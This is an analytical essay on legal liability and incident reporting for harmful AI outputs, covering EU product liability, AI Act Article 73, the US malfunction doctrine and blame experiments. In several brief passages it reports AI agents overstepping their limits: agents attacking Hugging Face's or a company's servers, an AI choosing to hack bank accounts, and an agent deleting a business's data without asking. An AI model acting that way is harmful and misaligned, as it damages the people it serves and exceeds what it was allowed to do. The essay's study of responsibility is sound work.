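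A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the labelling, the design, foreseeable uses, any recall, and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. The maker's specification is therefore relevant, but meeting it is not a complete defence. A product isn't defective merely because the maker later released a better version.

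The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Since the manufacturer usually holds most of the evidence, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present its data in an understandable form. Article 10 also lets claimants rely on several presumptions, which the defendant may rebut.

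| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
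| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these is likely |

### A missed tumour within the published error rate

Suppose a German hospital buys an X-ray program in 2027. The program is labelled as finding 90 of every 100 tumours, and its overall success rate stays at 90 percent. It marks one patient's scan as normal, and the radiologist relies on that result. A year later the patient learns that she has a tumour at the top of her lung, which was plainly visible in the first scan and has since spread.

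She can show an injury, but she can claim only for the harm the delay added, because she would have had cancer anyway. The defect is harder to prove.

The presumption for an obvious malfunction may not apply even though any trainee would have seen the tumour, because an obvious error is not necessarily an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, where nobody would seriously dispute that something was wrong with it. Here the maker can reply that it told the hospital to expect ten misses in 100. A court would probably reject the presumption for a single miss within that rate, but would be much more likely to accept it for a unit with corrupted memory that marked every scan that day as normal.

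The patient could instead argue that proof is excessively difficult. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible reason and says claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show the difficulty. However, she must also show that a defect is likely, and one miss is weak evidence of that.

A single miss will rarely make a defect likely if most programs are sound. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1 in 20 installed programs has a defect that doubles its miss rate from 10 to 20 percent. If 2,000 programs each read one scan with a tumour, the 100 defective programs will miss about 20 tumours and the 1,900 sound ones about 190. Only 20 of the 210 misses, or just under 10 percent, come from a defective program. If, according to the maker's records, this hospital's program had missed 10 of 50 tumours, the probability of a defect would be about a third. With 40 misses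 among 200 tumours, it would be more than 99 percent.

Disclosure may therefore matter more to her than the presumption about malfunctions. The scan and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was plainly visible would probably make her claim plausible enough for her to obtain the maker's test results. If these showed that the program had missed all 20 tumours at the top of the lung, she could argue that every copy had a design defect, whatever the program's overall success rate.

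The Court of Justice's earlier judgment in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015) supports that approach. The court held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A blind spot shared by every copy of a program is similar. But the judgment would help the patient less if the misses were spread evenly and matched the label, because the maker could argue that the risk was normal for such a product.

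She might still argue that 90 percent was not good enough. The legal test concerns what people in general are entitled to expect, and she never saw the label. If competent radiologists find 97 of 100 such tumours, printing "90 percent" on the label should not keep a worse program from being defective. If radiologists find only 85, her argument is much weaker. The rule about products meant to prevent damage gives her some support, but a court is unlikely to treat every missed tumour as proof of a defect, since no screening program could meet that standard.

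If she proved a defect, the radiologist's carelessness would not reduce what the maker owed her. The maker could still argue that the radiologist would have missed the tumour without the program, so the defect made no difference. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence suits an unforeseeable hazard better than a blind spot that a test on the right images would have exposed, and member states may exclude it in some circumstances. The maker also can't escape liability by showing that a later software update under its control introduced the defect.

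The claim is therefore most likely to fail if she has nothing but one wrong output and a published error rate that still holds.

### The American malfunction doctrine

American courts have a similar rule for cases in which a claimant can't identify the defect. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of US law, a jury may infer that a defect existed when the product was sold and that it caused the harm. The claimant needs evidence that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and that it didn't result solely from other causes.

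*Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003) shows how the second condition works. After a fatal house fire, the family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the family take the case to a jury even though they hadn't proved a specific fault in the refrigerator, because they had expert evidence that could rule out the stove.

The doctrine can apply to software. In 2013, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated without the driver's command, although the claimant's experts could not identify the precise software error responsible. Cars that are working properly don't ordinarily do this, so the main dispute was whether the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

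The doctrine suits errors that a working system would almost never make, such as a robotaxi swerving into a wall on a clear, empty road. It fits a missed tumour badly because tumours are often missed without any defect. Competent radiologists miss them, and so do programs that work as their makers promised. The European presumption for obvious malfunctions probably has the same limit.

When the two rules apply, an American jury may infer a defect but doesn't have to, whereas a European court must presume one unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. But American claimants have less need for a special disclosure rule, because they can already demand a wide range of documents from the other side before trial.

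### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive and cover claims based on carelessness. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault under national or EU law, but the directive would have helped them prove the rest of their case. It would not have created a new duty of care.

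Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, the ones the AI Act regulates most strictly. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Because it can be difficult to prove how a person's fault affected an AI system's output, the proposal would also have allowed courts to presume that link if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and showed that the output had caused the damage.

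The proposal referred to an AI system's "output" or its failure to produce one. A claimant would not have needed to call the output a malfunction, and whether the output fell within a published error rate would not have mattered. But the proposal would not have made anybody pay for a wrong output that reasonable care could not have prevented. It also did not aim to cover cases where the AI only gave advice and a person then made the harmful decision, so it would have done little for the patient with the missed tumour.

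In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected. The Commission formally withdrew it later that year, and people with a claim based on carelessness now have to rely on national law.

The European Parliament and Council expressly left such national claims intact. These claims matter most where the new Product Liability Directive does not apply. For instance, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's software has no injury or property damage, and a company whose servers an AI agent attacked is not a natural person. A patient may also want to sue a hospital that ignored a warning about the program, but a hospital that only uses a product is not its manufacturer.

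These claims will be easier in some countries than in others. German courts have helped claimants against manufacturers since a 1968 case about a contaminated poultry vaccine. Once the claimant shows that a defect arose in the manufacturer's operations and caused harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not careless. A claimant suing someone who only used the AI usually gets no such help and may have to work out what the user did wrong from records that the user holds. The withdrawn directive would have reduced that difficulty, but its help was limited and might not have changed many results.

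### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" counts as serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must report such an event to a national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the event, or 10 if somebody has died, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several countries. By comparison,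 American medical device makers usually have 30 days.

The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The rule is useful for software because a company could otherwise install a repair overnight, and nobody could then reproduce the error.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers two tests for a malfunction: whether "any function of the AI system" is not performing as intended, and whether the system fails to achieve the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and says the distinction between incidents and malfunctions is not strict, which is sensible because the same duty follows from either.

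DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, noted that the Act clearly defines neither term, and the draft does not fully settle the matter. Under the draft's second test, a wrong output within the stated error rate is not a malfunction, and is hard to call a deviation in performance. Yet the draft's examples of incidents or malfunctions begin with "misclassifications" and make no exception for expected ones. Another example is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis and harms the patient. A provider and an authority could therefore disagree about whether an error must be reported, with the provider relying on the definition and the authority on the examples.

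For serious harm, the examples are a better guide than the definition. The reporting duty is meant to give authorities an early warning, and they can't recognise a harmful pattern if each provider leaves out the errors it expected. Under the definition, a provider could also reduce the number of errors it has to report by promising less.

For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft covers much more than malfunctions. One of its examples is an electricity system that uses a stand-in for household income to decide whose power to cut, and so repeatedly cuts off poor areas. That system could be working exactly as designed. But the draft also limits this category to large-scale interference with people's rights, which is hard to reconcile with another of its examples, in which a credit-scoring program wrongly marks one person as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan.

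The draft covers user error more narrowly than the American rules for medical devices do. It excludes harm from users' wrong or unexpected use and from their unexpected errors, but includes misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that decides an error was unexpected may therefore have nothing to report, even if a confusing screen caused the error.

### Medical tests and other exceptions

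The draft's example of the medical image is partly misleading because, if an AI system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and its maker reports injuries under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules define an incident more broadly, to include malfunctions, user error caused by a device's ergonomic features, and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". If a manual failed to mention a blind spot at the top of the lung, that omission could count as an incident even if the program worked as specified.

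The EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests of samples such as blood or tissue deals with error rates most directly. A maker doesn't have to report an individual serious incident if it was an expected erroneous result that the maker had clearly documented and quantified. But it must report a significant increase in such results compared with the stated performance. For AI products with a published error rate, this approach is better than asking whether each wrong output was a malfunction. It spares regulators thousands of reports about expected errors but still requires a report when a miss rate rises from 10 percent to 20 percent. It depends on the maker learning of enough errors to notice an increase, and on regulators checking that the original rate was acceptable.

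Cars and aircraft have their own rules and are outside Article 73 altogether, so a robotaxi that passed a school bus in Europe would not lead to a report under this article. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### When the reporting duty starts

The Commission published its draft guidance on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the final version. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that no final version had appeared. The Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft.

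The starting date for the reporting duty in Article 73 is not entirely clear. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU amended the Act and delayed its main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, do not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions. But they delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the reporting duty has nothing to apply to without those rules. Latvijas Banka therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting too, which is the more practical reading.

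Some systems may never come under the duty. The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could stay exempt as long as its maker did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

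Providers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which may show how far it thinks the Act reaches into a company's internal tests.

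### The OECD's wider definition

The OECD, whose incident monitor gave inconsistent results for the Minab strike, defines an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm. The harms it covers are similar to those in the AI Act, but also include harm to communities. The European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework where possible.

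Because of the word "use", if a doctor uses a program that works as specified and its wrong answer leads to an injury, that is an incident whether or not anybody would call the answer a malfunction. The table compares the three texts, assuming that each one covers this kind of AI system and that, except in the last row, the wrong output seriously injures someone.

| Wrong output | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 73 | OECD definition |
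|---|---|---|---|
| A broken part caused it | Compensation likely, perhaps through the presumption for obvious malfunctions | Reportable | Incident |
| The error rate has risen above the stated level | Compensation likely if the claimant can obtain the figures | Reportable | Incident |
| The error rate is as stated | Compensation only if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect | Unclear under the draft guidance | Incident |
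| Somebody corrected it before it did harm | No compensation | Not reportable | At most a hazard (potential harm) |

The three texts differ most on harmful output from a system that works as specified. The OECD can use a wide definition because it is collecting information, and nobody has to pay or file a report as a result. A law that made companies compensate everyone harmed by the use of an AI system would be much harder to justify, since it would cover people harmed by a program that was safer than any alternative.

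A count of incidents under the OECD's definition has the same weakness as the FDA's reports, because it leaves out how often people used the system. An X-ray program that halved its miss rate but read ten times as many scans could have five times as many incidents.

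## The arguments for each label and for using neither

A radiologist and a program can miss the same tumour and do the same harm, but different legal rules usually determine who pays. Some legal scholars support this difference and would treat the program's wrong outputs as product faults. Others would judge those outputs as courts judge a person's mistakes. Safety engineers often reply that using either label can lead investigators to end an inquiry too early.

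### The argument for "malfunction"

In legal debates, the argument for calling a wrong output a malfunction is mostly an argument for strict liability. Its supporters think that when a program misses a tumour, the maker should pay as if something had broken, whether or not anything did.

One reason is that the maker has control that the patient lacks. The maker chooses the training images, decides how much testing is enough and can withdraw the product. The patient may not even know that a program read the scan. This reason is weaker for an AI agent whose customer decides which files it can delete.

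Carelessness is also hard to prove from outside, and so is a design defect. Peck, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, predicts that American courts will soon stop requiring proof of a better design, because it makes little sense to expect an injured person to examine and improve millions of lines of code. Reading a trained model's code would not help much anyway, since its behaviour depends on learned numbers. The word "defect" therefore does little for victims by itself, because a patient who has to prove that a better design was available needs much the same evidence as one who has to prove negligence.

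Strict liability can also give makers a stronger incentive to reduce errors. Suppose retraining an X-ray program would cost $2 million and prevent 30 late diagnoses, each of which does $100,000 of harm. The retraining is worth doing because it would prevent $3 million of harm. Under strict liability, the maker pays for every late diagnosis, so it will retrain the program without being told to. Under negligence law, it has the same incentive only if it expects a patient's lawyer to find out that retraining was possible and affordable. Strict liability therefore has the greatest advantage where makers know much more than outsiders do.

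The maker can also spread the cost of an injury, which might ruin a patient who had to bear it alone. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court wrote that manufacturers could insure against injuries, with the risk "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) think this reasoning extends to most companies that train or deploy AI. If a program reads 3 million scans a year and its misses cause $3 million of harm, covering that harm adds about $1 to the price of each scan.

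The law review article *Just Strict Liability* supports strict liability on moral grounds. It argues that people owe one another a human kind of care, and fail to give it when they delegate the work to an instrument that cannot perceive or act as a human would. On this view, they should pay for the resulting harm even if delegating was reasonable. The argument may explain why a patient could feel wronged by an excellent program, but it is hard to accept as a general rule if the program finds tumours that careful people miss.

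Opponents point out that no statistical system can avoid every error. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that small gains in accuracy eventually take enormous amounts of data and time. If makers pay for every error while people pay only for careless ones, the law can penalise a system that is safer than the people it replaces.

Suppose radiologists miss 20 tumours in 100, and 5 of those misses are careless and lead to successful claims. A program misses only 10, but all 10 lead to successful claims. Switching to the program would halve the misses but double the claims. At $100,000 a claim, the extra cost is $500,000 for every 100 tumours. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, this is $25 a scan, which could be enough to keep the program off the market. The ten additional patients whose tumours it would have found might benefit by far more than the extra cost,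 but the maker would not receive that benefit. Herbosch lists benefits to outsiders among the few features of AI that may call for changes to liability law.

Supporters can reply that strict liability covers only defective products, and a program that outperforms radiologists probably isn't defective. This largely resolves the objection, but the patient must again prove a defect.

Herbosch sees a good case for classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make that proof easier. A patient whose tumour was at the top of the lung could then point to the shortage of images of such tumours in the training set, and would not have to show that a better design was available. Herbosch would otherwise keep the existing rules, with adjustments, and finds that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, although many scholars think they are too unpredictable for existing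 law. Developers can generally foresee the type of output an agent will produce, even if nobody can foresee the particular output.

It is hard to decide what "adequate" means. A court can compare a cracked bottle with sound bottles from the same factory, but every copy of a program comes from the same training data. The court would need another standard, such as the maker's own plan for collecting images, but a maker with a modest plan would easily meet that standard.

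### The argument for "mistake"

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, compares three crane accidents. In the first, a careless operator drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, the crane is defective. In the third, a computer operating the crane drops the frame because it has misidentified the drop-off point. American law treats the computer's error like the defect in the crane. Abbott thinks it should be treated like the operator's error, because the computer has taken over a job that a person could do and has done it in the same way.

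His argument also depends on the claim that current law discourages people from using machines that would cause fewer accidents than a person. People generally pay only for accidents they cause carelessly, but he thinks suppliers of autonomous machines are probably strictly liable for accidents the machines cause. He therefore proposes that a manufacturer should escape strict liability if it proves that its computer is, on average, safer than a person. The court would then decide whether the computer's act was careless, rather than whether its design was. If the act was careless, the manufacturer would still pay, since a computer has no money and the threat of a lawsuit cannot influence it.

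The manufacturer could lose this protection. Abbott imagines that Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles for its self-driving cars, but injured people show that the real figure is one per 50 million. Tesla would then face strict liability again, presumably because human drivers fall somewhere between the two figures. Better average performance would not excuse a particular weakness either. If a program reads scans better than physicians overall but is poor at detecting lung cancer, its maker would probably be liable when it misses a lung tumour that a physician should have found.

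This gives clear answers in the two hardest cases of the missed tumour. The patient with the plain tumour at the top of the lung would win without hiring software experts, and the patient whose tumour was hidden behind the heart would lose. In the example of 100 tumours, if a competent radiologist would have found 2 of the 10 that the program missed, the maker would pay for those 2.

Whether Abbott's test is generous to makers depends on how much liability one thinks they face now. Abbott presents it as relief from strict liability. Advocates of a "computer driver" duty of care for robotaxis want a similar comparison because they think it would make claims easier to win. If product claims are as hard to prove as Peck suggests, Abbott's test might increase what makers pay.

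Abbott would eventually reverse the comparison and judge people against computers. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no person could have stopped in time. He would apply this rule only where automation was available and affordable. It would be harsh on careful drivers, but he thinks it would be more unfair to leave the child uncompensated.

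Comparing AI with a person is awkward if the two make different kinds of errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, or when they are tired, and often know that they are unsure. The language models they describe made errors that seemed scattered at random, with the same confidence as their correct answers. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. Existing safeguards, such as rotating casino dealers before they get tired, were not built for errors like these. (Schneier and Sanders also find some resemblances. Small changes in wording affect answers from models and from people in opinion polls.)

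Strange errors are less of a problem for Abbott's argument than they seem. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant argued that an English court should not hold him to an ordinary person's standard because he was less intelligent than most people, but the court held him to it anyway. By the same reasoning, a court need only ask whether a careful person would have avoided the computer's error, even if no person would ever have made it, so absurd errors are the easiest to condemn. The comparison could also require precautions that no employer would ask of a person. Schneier and Sanders, for example, suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words, which people would find intolerable.

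The objection that software errors repeat is harder to answer. A tired radiologist's lapse is little evidence of how other radiologists will read similar scans. But if 500 hospitals use a program that always misses obvious tumours at the top of the lung, and each hospital sees two such tumours a year, one flaw causes 1,000 misses a year. A verdict about one patient doesn't require the maker to fix the other copies. It would give later patients strong evidence, and the prospect of 1,000 claims might persuade the maker to act. But the maker faces that pressure only if enough patients discover the error and sue, while a recall can reach every copy at once.

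"Reasonable" is also hard to define once computers do things that people cannot. Abbott would then compare a computer with other computers, using the industry's customary, average or safest technology as the standard. If three programs on the market miss 5, 8 and 14 tumours in 100, the average is 9, so the program that misses 8 meets the average standard but not the safest one. The court is then comparing the error rates of products, which is similar to asking whether one of them is defective.

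### The argument for neither

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that accidents can happen when every part works. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they probably produced a brief signal, as legs of that kind normally did. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed, as its requirements said it should, and shut down the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. The designers had not considered what would happen when the two worked together. (The 737 MAX's flight-control software also did what its design required.)

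In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's work to AI. The premise is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people, procedures and organisations around the software, so harm can come from the way these parts interact. An investigator who looks only for a broken part or a bad decision may find one and stop without addressing the interaction, or may find neither and wrongly conclude that nothing needs to change.

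A more reliable part can even make the whole system less safe. Suppose a program misses 10 tumours in 100 and a radiologist who reads every scan independently misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, only 2 tumours in 100 will get past both. The hospital then buys a better program that misses 5, and the radiologists come to trust it so much that they stop looking at scans it calls normal. Now 5 tumours in 100 go unnoticed, more than twice as many as before, even though the new program may never have malfunctioned and each radiologist's trust may look reasonable. Unreliable parts can also be safe in the right system. Dobbe's example is weather forecasting in aviation, where wrong predictions are usually tolerable because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

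Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025. It divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions it listed unreliability, bias and loss of control, which it described as sources of "unintended harm". Dobbe objects that it is unclear whose intentions matter. The user of a chatbot may not expect a dangerous answer, but once developers know that such answers occur, they can foresee them. Focusing on users could shift responsibility onto people who have little chance of spotting the problem. Dobbe also thinks the experts confused the reliability of a model with the safety of the system around it.

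The objection about foreseeability is convincing, because "malfunction" suggests a surprise and a known error rate is expected. The category also stretches the word's meaning a long way, since a biased hiring model may reproduce its training data exactly as designed. But the experts were classifying risks, not deciding who should pay, and Dobbe acknowledges that they recommended system safety methods. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron goes too far, because the argument shows only that nobody can certify a model as safe without knowing how people will use it, not that every use is unsafe.

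*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to distrust both labels. It argues that many AI products do not work at all, and that debates about ethics often skip the question of whether they do. Some products attempt the impossible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. "Malfunction" suggests that a product normally functions, and "mistake" suggests that it has some underlying competence. High accuracy figures can hide the lack of either. If 5 people in 1,000 have cancer, a program that marks every scan as normal is right 99.5 percent of the time and never finds a tumour. It makes more sense to withdraw such a program than to investigate its errors one by one.

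Courts, however, have to decide who pays damages to an injured patient, and attributing the harm to an interaction between causes does not identify who should pay. An inquiry that lists a dozen contributing causes may also let every company involved blame the others.

The best reply is that finding causes and assigning payment are separate tasks. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible". A person or thing may have caused an event, have had a task or duty connected with it, be legally liable for it, or be morally responsible for it. An AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but the paper argues that it cannot have legal or moral duties. Investigators can therefore list the program, the hospital's staffing and the screen layout as causes, and leave a court to decide which people or companies had duties and failed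 in them, much as already happens in aviation.

Leveson's approach is a strong guide to investigating and preventing accidents, but a court still needs a liability rule, and the approach gives little help in choosing between negligence and strict liability. In an abstract that Robinette posted on LexBlog, the law professors Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey propose negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation for AI, depending on the use and the harm. They accept that it is uncertain whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject.

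### Whom people blame

In the United States, juries often decide these questions, so it matters whether a label changes whom they blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that had hacked bank accounts. In their first study, the user had told the system only to make money, and the system chose to hack on its own. On average, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap between each person's two ratings was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those gaps (an effect size of 0.66).

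A second study, with about 160 participants, varied who had chosen what.

| What the user and the AI chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants mostly blamed whichever one had chosen to hack the bank. This suggests that many people will judge an AI agent's harmful choice somewhat as they judge a person's. But hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, so the results may not apply to an AI system that misses a tumour.

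Accidents are a closer comparison. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about a driver's mistake that led to a crash, with either a human or a machine driving. They blamed the machine more, though the published statistics imply that this difference accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in blame. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) kept the accident the same and changed the equipment's name. In one story, a metal rod carried by either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" impaled a worker's shoulder. Across 24 such accidents, 145 people blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines on a seven-point scale. A repeat with 143 people gave a difference of 0.35. The name barely changed how much people blamed the manager in charge of safety.

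No known experiment describes the same wrong output to everyone and varies only whether it is called a "mistake" or a "malfunction". The closest is *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), in which 122 American students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous cold remedy. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" it. The chatbot's average responsibility ratings were almost identical, at 50 and 49 out of 100. According to a statistical model, though, students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when the story described it as acting for itself.

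In the same model, this version led readers to hold the company less responsible, but the simple averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, at 72 against 69. This is weak evidence that wording makes readers hold companies less responsible. The two versions also differed in several phrases, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of "made an error".

Averages may hide a division among readers, since the students' ratings of the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that the most important influence on blame was whether people thought a machine could be blamed at all, and some rejected the idea outright. A machine's appearance may matter as well as the wording. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that people seem to see an expressive robot's error as a social violation and a motionless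 robot's as mechanical, though that research measured trust, not blame.

Blaming the AI could cost a victim money, because the AI cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data, and to divide 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and saw no separate fault in the company.

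The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this is arithmetic, since removing one party raises the others' percentages. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent). No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still included, so the study cannot rule out that some jurors changed their minds because they were asked twice.

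One juror's answers show how assigning fault to an AI could affect a victim's compensation. The juror first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, she could recover $75,000. She could have recovered $90,000 if the company had taken on all of the AI's share.

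If the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own part, she would collect $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. The company would then owe her the whole $75,000, but she would still lose the $15,000 attributed to the extra blame.
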